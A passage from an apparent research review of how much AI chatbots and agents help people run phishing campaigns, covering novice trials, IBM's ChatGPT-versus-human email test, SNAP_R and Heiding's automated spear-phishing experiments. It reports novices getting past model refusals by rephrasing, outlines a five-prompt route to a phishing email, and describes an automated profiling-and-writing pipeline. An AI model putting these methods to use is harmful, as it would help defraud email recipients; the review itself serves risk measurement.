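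The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. In the biology trial, too, model users were more likely to start tasks. Helping people get started could increase the number of attackers even if it hardly improved anyone's success rate. A trial can't properly measure how many people would take up scamming because a chatbot made it look manageable, since it recruits people and pays or asks them to try.

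Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their ordinary safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues ran the biology trial with the safety classifiers switched off. Refusals may be less of an obstacle in phishing. DFRLab's participants usually got past them by rephrasing the question, and DFRLab points out that text for a malicious email can closely resemble text for a harmless one.

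These results are for people using chatbots from 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

### Phishing without people

RAND's trial covered network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, but not social engineering. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* did cover phishing, but with a different kind of test.

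For that part, Wan and colleagues had one language model invent profiles of victims, with details such as occupation, interests and cultural background, and a second model play the victim. The model under test chatted with the simulated victim, trying to build rapport and persuade them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Besides Llama 3, the researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo and two openly available models, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B. They used a version of Llama without safety training so that refusals wouldn't hide its abilities.

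A judge model scored 250 conversations for each model tested. Four people also rated 10 test cases per model for persuasiveness, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had produced each conversation. Their average ratings were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 1.53 for Mixtral. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help scale up moderately convincing spear phishing, but probably posed no greater risk than models already available.

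The human ratings correlated strongly with the judge model's scores (r = 0.89), which is good evidence that the judge model can stand in for human raters. But the raters were assessing the attacker's persuasion skills and weren't targets themselves, so the correlation doesn't show that the simulated victims behaved like real ones. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not act like people. A model playing a victim might be too agreeable, or might keep chatting when a real person would have gotten bored and left.

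No human attacker took part in the phishing test either, so the models could not be compared with an unaided novice or expert. The report therefore measured uplift only for hacking, where it found no significant effect. But its summary table lists the two tests one above the other as risks to third parties, so a hurried reader could conclude that Meta had also found no uplift for phishing.

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* handles this distinction better. It discusses two early studies in which phishing emails written by language models did worse than those written by humans, and notes that the humans were relatively expert. It therefore concludes that the models probably offered skilled attackers little, but might still help people who had no experience of phishing or weren't fluent in the target's language. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the report's own experiment didn't test it.

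### A person on the other side

Success at deception depends partly on whom the attacker happens to reach, so experts often fail and beginners sometimes succeed. Someone who receives a fake delivery text may be busy, suspicious or expecting a parcel that day, whereas a practice server with a known weakness responds the same way to anyone who types the right commands. The unaided students in the Brigham Young University pilot had a 21% success rate, which is a very rough figure but well above zero.

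A starting rate like that makes a floor effect less likely for clicks, although one could still occur for rarer outcomes such as stolen money. It also limits the relative uplift. If unaided novices deceive 20% of recipients, a model can multiply their success by at most five. If experts deceive only 30%, a novice who matches them has improved by a factor of just 1.5, but that would still mean 100 more victims per thousand recipients. A ratio that would look small in a biology trial could therefore mean a lot of harm in phishing.

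A novice can also copy a model's text straight into a phishing email, whereas novices in the laboratory had to carry out its advice by hand, and much could go wrong along the way. Most adults can tell whether an email reads naturally, but a beginner can't see that a DNA sequence is wrong. The desk-based biology tasks are therefore probably a closer parallel to writing phishing messages than the laboratory tasks are. Setting up a fake website is more like the hacking challenges, and moving stolen money isn't like any of these tasks.

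Finally, novices in biology and hacking could keep trying, and they often got clear feedback. If a password doesn't open the next level, the participant can describe the failure to the chatbot and ask what to do. A phisher whose email goes unanswered doesn't know whether the recipient saw through it or never opened it, so the chatbot has little to diagnose. A second attempt on the same person may also raise suspicion. Longer scams provide more feedback, because every reply shows how the victim is reacting and the novice can paste it into the chatbot.

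## Laboratory studies in which amateurs write the phishing emails

Researchers can test phishing messages on people without emailing anyone's real inbox by having one group of participants write the messages and a second group sort or rank them. These studies come closer to a novice trial than the biology and hacking studies do. But in each one described here, either nobody used a language model, only the researchers used one, or the messages had no recipients.

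### Amateurs without a model

For *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) recruited 105 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them to play phishers. They did not ask about security expertise, so although most participants were probably amateurs, a few may have worked in computer security. All were native English speakers, and 77% rated their written English as very advanced. The study therefore can't show how well people write scams in a foreign language, where a model should help most with the wording.

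Each phisher read a short introduction to common tricks, passed a quiz and did some practice rounds. They then received one of ten real phishing emails as an example and wrote eight emails, either editing the previous text or starting over.

Participants earned $1 plus another dollar for every 1,000 points, up to 4,000 points. They began with 2,000 points and spent 200 to launch each email. They could earn back up to 200 points by changing the text, which represented getting past a spam filter. The game also offered a single 2,000-point prize for fooling a recipient, but no recipients were involved. Instead, a random draw awarded the prize to a participant who had made at least 50 character edits, with odds that improved each round.

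Rajivan and Gonzalez later paid 340 other people $1.50 each to act as recipients and sort 20 emails for a fictional office manager called Sally. Ten of the emails were harmless, and ten were phishing emails, each from a different phisher. They told the recipients that the study was about managing email, because people who know they are looking for phishing raise more false alarms. For each email, the recipient could respond immediately, flag it, leave it in the inbox, delete it, or delete it and block the sender. Five recipients saw each phishing email.

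Those five reactions gave each email a score from 5 to 25, and each phisher's result was the average of these scores. This works for ranking phishers, but it doesn't show the number of victims. An email scores 15 if all five people leave it in the inbox, but also if two respond immediately, one leaves it, and two delete it and block the sender. An attacker would much prefer the second email, so an uplift study with this design should report the share of recipients who responded.

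Five tactics were associated with higher scores: reporting a problem, claiming a shared interest, posing as a friend, sending a notification and sounding like an authority. The evidence for authority is the weakest and falls short of the usual significance threshold for a two-sided test. Emails that offered deals, sold illegal goods or took a cheerful tone scored lower. Deadlines made no clear difference. The phishers chose their own tactics, so some of these results may mean only that better writers preferred certain tactics.

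Phishers who kept to a few tactics also did better than those who tried many. Rajivan and Gonzalez suggest that attackers who persist with a tactic get better at it. But phishers' points depended on edits and luck, so they couldn't learn which emails persuaded people. It seems more likely that some started with a good idea and had no reason to abandon it. Neither heavier editing nor higher scores on a creativity test were associated with better results.

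People who received a work-related or social initial example wrote more persuasive emails than people who received a password warning or a special offer. The published figures imply that the example explains about 15% of the variation between phishers, after allowing for chance. This matters for measuring uplift because a chatbot gives a beginner, among other things, a decent text to start from. A web search can also turn up examples of phishing emails, which is another reason to give unaided novices web search.

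The method is also cheap. Payments to participants came to at most $1,035, before the platform's fees. To turn it into an uplift study, researchers could give half the phishers a language model, mix everyone's emails in the same inboxes and pay for actual responses. The 340 recipients were enough for about 680 emails, or roughly 32 reactions per phisher. Suppose, as in the earlier sample-size example, that 12% of recipients fall for an unaided novice and 20% for an assisted one. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, two arms of 52 phishers would be more than enough. At 0.2, each arm would need about 74, or some 40 more people in total. (This ignores a smaller complication, which is that each recipient reacts to ten phishing emails.)

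### Students against GPT-4

The Brigham Young University pilot included a language model, but the students who wrote its human messages didn't use it. According to *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, these were 99 undergraduates, either cybersecurity students or honors students taking a course on deception. All had received some instruction and practice in phishing, so they were better prepared than novices as defined here. They had about 15 minutes to write up to four text messages and received extra credit for taking part.

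The 25 targets had supplied details about their jobs, their hobbies and something they had recently posted online. The students and GPT-4 worked from the same prompts. Each target received 12 printed messages, half from the students and half from GPT-4, ranked them and marked the point above which they would intend to click. GPT-4's lead of 6.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to 16.3, so the students' messages could have been slightly better or much worse. KSL reported that AI matched or beat humans in 80% of cases, but the paper's own count gives 72%, with 12 targets favouring GPT-4, seven favouring the students and six tied.

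The researchers also discarded about a third of the students' 363 messages because they were incomplete, didn't ask for a click or were otherwise unusable. If they had kept those messages and none had attracted a click, the students' rate would have been about 14%, half of GPT-4's rate, instead of 21%. A model may help a beginner in a hurry largely by avoiding unusable messages, and screening removes that benefit from the comparison.

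The use of shortened links probably also hurt the students' results. Most students typed a placeholder such as "[URL]" where the link should go, whereas only one GPT-4 message had a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholders with shortened links, which ten of the 25 targets said they distrusted.

GPT-4's messages were also 41% longer on average, and longer messages attracted more intended clicks. After adjustment for length and topic, the odds ratio in GPT-4's favour falls from 1.43 to 1.16, and neither figure is statistically significant. But if a model helps by supplying details that a rushed novice would leave out, adjusting for length removes some of the effect being studied.

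The topic of the message mattered more than who wrote it. Targets said they would click on 38% of the job-related messages, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those based on social media posts. The difference between the job-related messages and each of the other types was statistically significant. This fits the advantage of work-related examples in Rajivan and Gonzalez's study, and suggests that choosing the pretext is a large part of the skill. But the researchers assigned the topics in the pilot, so it couldn't detect any uplift from a chatbot suggesting the target's job to a novice who might otherwise have chosen a hobby.

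The pilot needed more targets, and its researchers estimate that about 100 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.7 points. Adding targets afterwards was impractical because the students had written each message for a particular person.

### Expert emails restyled by GPT-4

A study from Carnegie Mellon University looks at first like a test of people working with a model. Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Training Users Against Human and GPT-4 Generated Social Engineering Attacks*, used four sets of 360 emails, each containing both phishing and harmless messages:

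- plain text by human experts
- the same expert text with a design added by GPT-4
- text and design both by GPT-4
- the same GPT-4 text with the design removed

Cybersecurity experts had written the human text for an earlier study. The researchers then prompted GPT-4 either to add design features such as banners and logos or to write a new email with the same characteristics. Neither novices nor the experts used the model. The paper treats the two mixed sets as joint work by humans and GPT-4, but the fourth set contains no human writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) also took its human-written emails from experts, so that comparison has no novice arm either.

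Malloy and colleagues recruited 268 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 207 of them (the exclusions they list would leave 206). Each participant labelled emails from one set as phishing or harmless, judging ten without feedback, then 40 with feedback, then another ten without. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $12 for good performance.

The main outcome was the change in accuracy between the first ten emails and the last ten. Accuracy improved by 1.5 percentage points when experts wrote the text and GPT-4 did the design, but by 10.4 points when GPT-4 did both. This was the only significant difference between any two sets (p = 0.033). Whether experts or GPT-4 wrote the text made no significant difference overall.

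From this, Malloy and colleagues conclude that emails combining human and GPT-4 work are harder for people to deal with. But the outcome measures how much people learned, while an attacker cares whether the email works the first time. People might learn to spot GPT-4's style over 40 rounds of feedback and still have fallen for it at the start. The accuracy figure also counts harmless emails mistaken for phishing, and accuracy on harmless emails fell in both mixed sets. Such mistakes are a problem for a training course but don't help a phisher.

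Another weakness is that Malloy and colleagues excluded 18 people because their accuracy had improved far less than average. They set this rule in advance, but it selects people by the outcome the study measures.

The study raises the possibility that a model helps more with an email's appearance than with its wording. Many beginners can write a passable message, but few can code a convincing company layout. A test of this would need novices who design emails with and without a model, and recipients who have not just been trained to detect phishing.

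Participants who believed that more of the emails were AI-written also labelled more of them as phishing. If real recipients react the same way, suspicion of AI could cancel some of a novice's uplift. But the targets in the Brigham Young pilot correctly identified a message's source only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. People who can't recognise AI text would apply their suspicion to human-written messages too, which would make everyone's phishing less effective without removing the advantage of using a model.

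### Novices with chatbots, but no recipients

*Jailbreaking Generative AI* describes a student exercise in which novices used chatbots. The difference in completion between its two groups was so large that it would almost never occur by chance. This is good evidence that the chatbots helped these students finish the exercise, but a finished attack can still be unconvincing.

The same paper also reports a test on recipients, but with emails written by ChatGPT rather than the students. Researchers sent them to 12 members of a security research laboratory, and three followed the link. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The missing experiment is to send messages from both groups of students to the same kind of recipients and count an unfinished attack as a failure.

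The evidence on long conversations has a similar gap. The human operators in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* were university recruits with six hours of training, but the experiment didn't give them a language model.

### What sorting and ranking can show

These methods are best for comparing messages. Researchers can show the same people emails from assisted and unaided novices, balance the topics and ask why a message seemed suspicious. They can't learn how many people would fall for the same messages in ordinary life, because people's choices about a test email only weakly predict their behaviour. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), in which participants knowingly judged simulated phishing with different amounts of workplace detail, does not claim to estimate real success rates.

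The measured difference between two groups of novices is accurate only if any distortion in the study affects both groups equally. Suppose that in real inboxes, 12% of people fall for emails written by unaided novices and 16% for emails written by assisted ones. Participants in a study read more carefully and notice clumsy wording that a busy person would miss, so the rates in the study might be 6% and 14%. The measured uplift would then be 8 points, twice the real figure.

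Another problem is that people sorting Sally's fictional inbox don't know who her friends are or what she is working on, so an email from an invented colleague can pass as genuine. In the Brigham Young pilot, the targets judged messages about their own lives and caught such mistakes at once. One pointed out that nobody called Mike worked at their workplace, and another that payments weren't part of their job. Language models readily invent plausible details, so tests with a fictional recipient probably make them look better at tailored phishing than they are.

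Having targets rank messages written for them avoids that problem, but the pilot's targets saw the messages on printed cards, with no sender's number or working link. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the point where people say they would stop clicking matches what they do with live messages, and they recommend comparing the method with authorised field tests.

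## IBM's five-minute email and the separate measurement of time and cost

In 2023, IBM ran an authorised field test on employees of a global healthcare company. Its professional social engineers, part of X-Force Red, wrote one phishing email, and ChatGPT wrote another. The test shows that a model can make an attack both less successful and much faster to prepare. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

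### The test and its limits

Stephanie Carruthers, IBM's "chief people hacker", describes on Security Intelligence, the company's security blog, how her team used five prompts to get a phishing email from ChatGPT. The team first asked what worries healthcare employees, and the answers included career advancement and job stability. It then asked which social engineering and marketing techniques to use and whom to impersonate (the answer was an internal human resources manager). Finally, it asked for the email itself. The whole process took five minutes, whereas the team usually needs about 16 hours to prepare a phishing email.

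The human team first found a blog post about the company's new wellness programme, favourable employee comments about it on Glassdoor, and the name of its manager on LinkedIn. Their email asked staff to answer a five-question survey by Friday.

According to SecurityWeek, 800 employees received each email. The news site VentureBeat reports that 14% clicked on the human email and 11% on ChatGPT's, while 51% reported the human email as suspicious and 59% reported ChatGPT's. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Generative AI Can Save Phishers Two Days of Work* gives 52% instead of 51%.)

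With 800 recipients per email, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap in clicks runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap in reports is larger and very unlikely to be due to chance. It may matter more to an attacker, because a security team that receives a report can warn the other recipients or delete the email from their inboxes.

However, the intervals apply only to these two emails, and ChatGPT might have picked a better topic on a second run. The human email wasn't typical of the team's work either. Vumetric's *Generative AI Can Write Phishing Emails, But Humans Are Better At It* (2023) gives the average click rate in X-Force Red's tests as 18%, and the usual rate at this company as 8%. TechRepublic attributes the 8% rate to the company's monthly phishing tests, which use templates. Both emails may have exceeded 8% partly because they didn't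 look like the monthly test.

Two other organisations saw the emails and withdrew because they expected the emails to succeed too often, so the one that stayed may have been unusually confident in its staff. IBM, which sells security services, also ran the test and reported the results itself.

The biggest limitation for measuring uplift is that no novice took part. Carruthers had nearly a decade of experience, and the five minutes exclude the time her team spent experimenting with and refining the five prompts. A beginner might not know to ask about employees' worries first. The 16 hours are the team's usual time, not a measurement for this email.

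### Clicks per hour

The human email got about 112 clicks and ChatGPT's about 88. Divided by preparation time, that comes to 7 clicks per hour for the team and about 1,060 for ChatGPT, or roughly 150 times as many, even though the success rate fell by 3 percentage points. The calculation has two parts:

clicks per hour = click rate × recipients reached per hour of work

ChatGPT's click rate was 0.79 times the team's, but it reached 192 times as many recipients per hour of preparation, so it got about 150 times as many clicks per hour of preparation.

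Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether the attacker is short of targets or time. An attacker targeting one company has a fixed list of employees, so using ChatGPT would get them 24 fewer clicks and save two working days. If any company would do, the attacker could use those two days to prepare many more emails, if they had enough addresses to send them to.

The figure of 150 also overstates the gain because it covers only the email. Suppose a whole campaign takes 40 hours, with 16 spent on the email and 24 on other work, such as building a fake login page and using the stolen passwords. If the email takes five minutes, the campaign still takes about 24 hours, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast. An instant email would give about the same speedup, because the other 24 hours of work would remain.

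The lower click rate reduces the gain further, to about 1.3 times as many clicks per hour of the campaign. If the other work took more than about 58 hours, the human email would produce more clicks per hour than ChatGPT's, even though it took 16 hours to prepare. An attacker who can use the same fake site for several emails would gain more from ChatGPT, because they build the site only once.

### A contest on Twitter

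Automation had already made phishing much faster in 2016, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, built SNAP_R, a tool that posted personalised phishing messages on Twitter. Its small neural network took a topic from the target's posts and wrote a short message about it. The link in the message was harmless. The tool competed for two hours with a person, whom Gizmodo names as the Forbes journalist Thomas Fox-Brewster.

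The tool reached 819 people and got 275 clicks, a rate of 34%. The journalist got 49 clicks, but the researchers' accounts differ on how many people he contacted. *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, Seymour and Tully's conference slides, gives about 200, which makes his click rate about 25%. Their later paper, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), gives 129, which makes it 38%. It therefore isn't clear whether the tool or the journalist was more persuasive. Gizmodo reported that the tool had a substantially better conversion rate, which fits only the count in the slides.

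The comparison of clicks per hour doesn't depend on the disputed number:

| Comparison | Click rate, AI relative to human | Recipients per hour, AI relative to human | Clicks per hour, AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.79 | 192 | about 150 |
| ZeroFOX, 129 human targets | 0.88 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| ZeroFOX, about 200 human targets | 1.37 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

The ZeroFOX click counts are upper limits, because web crawlers also follow links. Because of these crawlers, Seymour and Tully could only place the click rate in a separate test on 90 people at somewhere between 30% and 66%. In that test, the tool posted each message at the hour when its target was usually active. They switched this feature off for the contest to measure speed, and they say this drastically reduces the click rate. The journalist also favoured speed, pasting prepared messages to users of different hashtags, so the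 contest doesn't show how well he could have done with messages written for each person.

It also leaves out the work of building the tool, which took about two months according to Computerworld. If that meant 320 hours, the journalist could have collected about 7,800 clicks in that time at his contest pace. The tool would have to run for about 57 hours to collect as many. Automation of this kind saves work only if the attacker uses it enough to make up for the work of building it.

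### The economics of automated spear phishing

Heiding and colleagues included such initial costs in an economic analysis of their own experiment, in which automated emails did as well as expert ones, with click rates of about 54%. They conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The details are in their 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Its estimate of the profit from an hour's work amounts to this:

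profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) / t − w

Most of the inputs are assumptions or outside estimates:

- p is the chance that a target clicks, taken from the experiment.
- q is the chance that a click leads to money. No credible figures exist, so the researchers used the share of visitors who become customers in legitimate online marketing: 0.6% (low), 2.35% (medium) or 7.9% (high).
- m is the money from each paying victim, $136 according to an industry estimate.
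- C is the cost of sending one email, which is 1 cent for new web domains, plus 4 cents for the language model in the automated version.
- t is the working time per target, 30 minutes for experts and one minute for the automated tool.
- w is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job, $34.55 an hour in the US or $5.47 in Russia.

A profit of zero therefore means that phishing pays as well as an ordinary job. At the US wage, experts do worse than that at all three values of q. At the Russian wage, the results are:

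| Chance that a click pays (q) | Experts, profit per hour | Automated tool, profit per hour | Targets needed to recover the cost of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$4.6 | $17.9 | 54,123 |
| 2.35% | −$2.0 | $94.8 | 10,213 |
| 7.9% | $6.1 | $338.6 | 2,859 |

The last column includes an initial cost of $16,120, for 260 hours of development at a US machine learning engineer's hourly wage of $62. The break-even audience is this cost divided by the profit per target. At the highest value of q, a target brings in about $5.79 on average. After 5 cents for sending the email and 9 cents for a minute's work, $5.64 remains, so the attacker needs about 2,860 targets to break even.

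The claim of 50 times more profit probably comes from the bottom row, where the tool's hourly profit of $338.6 is about 56 times the experts' $6.1. That row is the only one of the six combinations of wage and q in which experts make a profit. Profit per target is $5.64 with the tool and $3.07 with experts, so an attacker with a fixed list of targets would less than double their profit by automating, even before paying for the tool.

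The hourly ratio depends heavily on the 30 minutes of expert time per target. That figure is reasonable for tailored emails, since the researchers spent about 34 minutes per person when they researched four people and wrote to each individually. But in the experiment, everyone in the expert group got the same email. Dividing the 30 minutes among the group's 25 people raises the experts' earnings to about $285 an hour in the bottom row and cuts the tool's advantage from 56 times to 1.2 times. The preprint argues that a single email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience, which is probably right. An attacker could still write one for each group of similar people, and nobody tested whether experts who spent half an hour on each person would get more than 54%.

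The control group, which received adapted spam, has the same problem. Its recipients also all got the same email, but the calculation includes 15 minutes of work for each of them, and in its results this kind of phishing is never profitable. That is hard to reconcile with how common bulk phishing is. If an attacker spent 15 minutes on an email, sent it to 1,000 people and got a tenth of the experiment's click rate, they would still make about $27 at the medium value of q. That is more per hour than an attacker makes with the automated tool in the same row.

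The one minute allowed for the tool matters just as much. It is an assumption about supervision, since the preprint says elsewhere that full automation removes all manual time. Profit per hour of human work stops being a useful measure when that time is close to zero, because small changes in the assumption change the result so much. At two minutes per target, the tool's hourly profit in the bottom row would be $167, and at ten seconds it would be about $2,060.

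The calculation also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. The researchers acknowledge that this makes every method look too profitable. If each paying victim took another five hours of work, the tool's hourly profit at the medium value of q would fall from $94.8 to about $15.

The results also depend on the click rate. Participants had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, and had signed up to receive marketing emails, so other targets might click less often. If only 10% of targets clicked, the break-even audience at the medium value of q would rise from about 10,000 to about 90,000. At the lowest value, each email would cost more than it earned, so the tool would never recover its cost.

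The preprint also reports that for groups of about 5,000, the tool is more profitable than experts whatever the value of q. The crossover calculated from its own inputs is slightly higher, at about 6,200. More importantly, at the medium value both methods lose about $6,300 at that size, so "more profitable" just above it means only that the tool loses less than the experts do.

Despite these problems, the analysis supports a narrower conclusion. If tailored emails work much better than bulk ones, automation helps an attacker by letting them send tailored emails to far more people with little extra work. Seymour and Tully made a similar argument in 2016. In their slides, they contrasted bulk phishing, which takes little effort and gets click rates of 5–14%, with manual spear phishing, which takes much more effort and gets 45%. They presented their tool as a way to get over 30% with little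 effort.

### What saved hours mean for novices and experts

An expert can already write a phishing email, so a model that does it faster gives them more time for other targets or other parts of the attack. The value of that time is fairly easy to calculate. IBM's team, for example, could decide whether cutting 16 hours of work to five minutes was worth getting slightly fewer clicks.

The same time-saving calculation may not make sense for a novice. If someone can't write a convincing email in 16 hours, a ChatGPT email written in five minutes gives them a new ability rather than 16 saved hours. In a trial, this should appear as a higher success rate. Other novices could have written a passable email in an afternoon, so the model saves them time. A trial needs to distinguish these effects because new ability creates new attackers, while saved time makes existing ones more productive.

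The existing time figures don't measure how much time language models save novice social engineers. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves to represent experienced phishers, and IBM's 16-hour figure comes from professionals. RAND found that AI made novices 2.2 times faster at hacking challenges, but that figure covers only those who finished.

One solution is to record how long each novice takes to produce a usable email and keep those who never manage it in the analysis. Suppose ten novices work without a model and ten with one, for up to eight hours. Four of the unaided novices and nine of the assisted ones finish, and the median time for all ten assisted novices is one hour. Because fewer than half of the unaided novices finished, their median is more than eight hours. Researchers can report that the typical novice was at least eight times faster with the model and that five more people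 finished.

The $16,120 cost of building the tool covers 260 hours of skilled programming, which most novices couldn't do however much time they had. The Harvard preprint limits its conclusion to phishers with some technical ability, although TechRadar's *The fake Rolex problem* cites it in arguing that AI makes phishing profitable at scale for almost anyone.

A novice might get around this by buying a finished tool. When IBM ran its test, X-Force had seen chatbots with few or no restrictions, such as WormGPT, for sale on online forums, but it had not seen attackers use generative AI widely. If a tool as good as the researchers' cost $500, the break-even audience at the medium value of q would fall from 10,213 to about 320. The price and quality of such tools therefore matter more to a novice than the language model's cost of four cents per email.

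Good prompts could spread in the same way. IBM published an outline of its five prompts, so a beginner can now follow an approach that took experts time to develop. Heiding and colleagues withheld their prompt template of more than 2,000 characters for security reasons. Prompts may matter less with newer models. In IBM's *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot*, Carruthers says that very few prompts are now enough to produce a phishing message meant just for her. A trial could test how much prompts matter by giving expert prompts to one group of assisted novices, letting another group write their own, and comparing clicks and hours spent.

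## The spear-phishing experiments of Heiding and colleagues

The click rates in the Harvard economic analysis come from the second of three experiments that Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, ran with various colleagues between 2023 and 2025. These rates are probably the best-known evidence that AI can phish as well as people can. In all three experiments, the emails went to people's real inboxes, which makes the results more realistic than sorting or ranking tests. But none of the experiments recruited novices to write the emails, and the groups were small.

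### Gift cards in 2023

For *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at a university. Recruits received a $5 gift card for answering questions about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read, and for agreeing to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them about the phishing and the click tracking only afterwards.

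Everyone received a Starbucks-themed email in one of four versions, chosen at random:

- an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers (the control)
- an email that GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence request
- an email that the researchers wrote by hand, following the V-Triad
- an email that GPT-4 wrote with guidance from the V-Triad

The V-Triad is a set of rules for writing phishing emails, from a book by Arun Vishwanath, one of the researchers. Under these rules, an email should look credible, be relevant to the recipient, and have links and forms that behave as the recipient expects.

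The paper gives each click rate as a range, such as 43–81% for the combined method. These ranges are not confidence intervals. The lower figure counts all recruits, and the higher one counts only "active" recruits, meaning those who either clicked or answered a follow-up survey. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of each group that was active:

| Email | Click rate, all recruits | Click rate, active recruits | Share active |
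|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scam | 19% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 68% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% | 53% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the combined method did almost as well as the V-Triad alone, or better, but this is true only among active recruits. Among all recruits, the handwritten V-Triad email was 26 percentage points ahead. The figures for active recruits are biased upwards because everyone who clicked counts as active, while anyone who distrusted the email and ignored the survey is excluded. This rule excluded nearly half the combined group. Some of them may never have seen the email, but a real attacker's emails also go unread, so the figures for all recruits are the better guide.

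With about 28 people per group, the V-Triad email's lead over GPT-4's is too large to plausibly be due to chance. GPT-4's 11-point lead over the existing scam could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 33 points.

The GPT-4 email also did worse partly because of the researchers' prompt. The V-Triad and combined emails named the recipient's university, but the GPT-4 email didn't. The researchers also added a logo to those two. A beginner could easily have typed the one-sentence prompt, so the GPT-4 group looks a little like novices with a chatbot. But the researchers had tried several prompts before settling on one, and had already picked the Starbucks theme with help from the recruits' answers.

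Two other details make the click rates hard to compare with those of other studies. A footer in every email said that the email was part of a research study and didn't come from Starbucks, although only one person mentioned noticing the footer. And people who didn't click received the same email again three days later, so the rates cover up to two attempts per person.

### Tailored emails in 2024

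Heiding and colleagues ran the second experiment in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2026. They recruited 101 people in much the same way, again offering $5 and promising targeted marketing emails. This time recruits gave only their affiliation and field of work or study.

The main change was a tool that automated most of the attack. For each recruit, a search agent based on GPT-4o started from the sign-up details and looked through public web pages, usually two to five, until it had enough for a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email using the profile and a long set of instructions from the researchers. In one example, the email praised the recipient's recent paper and invited them to join a related project. The tool also sent the emails and recorded who clicked the links, which led to a survey about the study.

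The researchers rated 88% of the profiles as accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. The researchers acknowledge that the sign-up details made it easy to find the right person, even one with a common name. People at universities also tend to have public pages about their work. An attacker with a list of names from the general population would probably get worse profiles.

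The recruits were randomly divided between four kinds of email. The paper states the number of clicks only for the expert email, but the other numbers follow from its percentages:

| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
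| Automated, with a human in the loop | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The automated emails outperformed the adapted spam by 42 points, with an interval from about 17 to 61, so even the low end is a large difference.

The evidence that AI performed "on par" with experts is much weaker. The two click rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from about −26 to 26 points, so the automated emails could be far worse or far better than the expert email. The researchers chose their sample size to detect large effects. With groups this small, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AI and experts only if it was around 35 points or more. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would require about 190 people per group, and 5 points would require about 760.

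A formatting mistake in the expert emails makes the tie fragile. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link ran past the intended phrase and covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked. The paper compares this with the 54% rate for the whole expert group, but that group includes the same 11 people. Of the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%.

The difference between eight out of 11 and five out of 13 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). If it isn't, a correctly formatted expert email would probably have done worse than the automated ones, and AI would have beaten the experts instead of matching them. The researchers suggest that the long link caught people's attention, or that a human-looking error made the email seem more genuine. Some people may also have touched the text by accident while scrolling on a phone.

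Many participants may never have seen their email. According to the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Since 44 people clicked, only 16 of the 57 who didn't click claimed the reward. If one group happened to include a few more people who never saw the email than another, each extra person would lower its click rate by about 4 points.

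### Did AI catch up with experts in a year?

The researchers present the 2024 result as a big improvement on 2023, when GPT-4 alone did far worse than the V-Triad. In the preprint, they draw a straight line through the two years' results and project that models will soon outperform human experts. Models improved a great deal between the two experiments, but the comparison exaggerates how much of the change came from the models.

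The human benchmark fell from 69% of all recruits clicking on the handwritten email in 2023 to 54% clicking on the expert email in 2024. The 2023 recruits had two chances to click, which may explain some of the fall. The automated emails would have been 15 points behind the 2023 figure.

The models also had much more support in 2024. In 2023, everyone in the GPT-4 group got the same email, generated from a one-sentence prompt. A year later, each person got their own email, based on web research and on instructions that included established persuasion techniques. GPT-4 might have done much better with the same support. A test of progress in the models would give the old and new models the same tool and the same targets.

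Heiding and colleagues also judged that 71% of the AI emails needed no changes in 2024, up from 25% in 2023. This is consistent with models having improved, but the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so they may come from as few as four emails. The researchers were also rating the output of a tool they had built.

### Older volunteers in 2025

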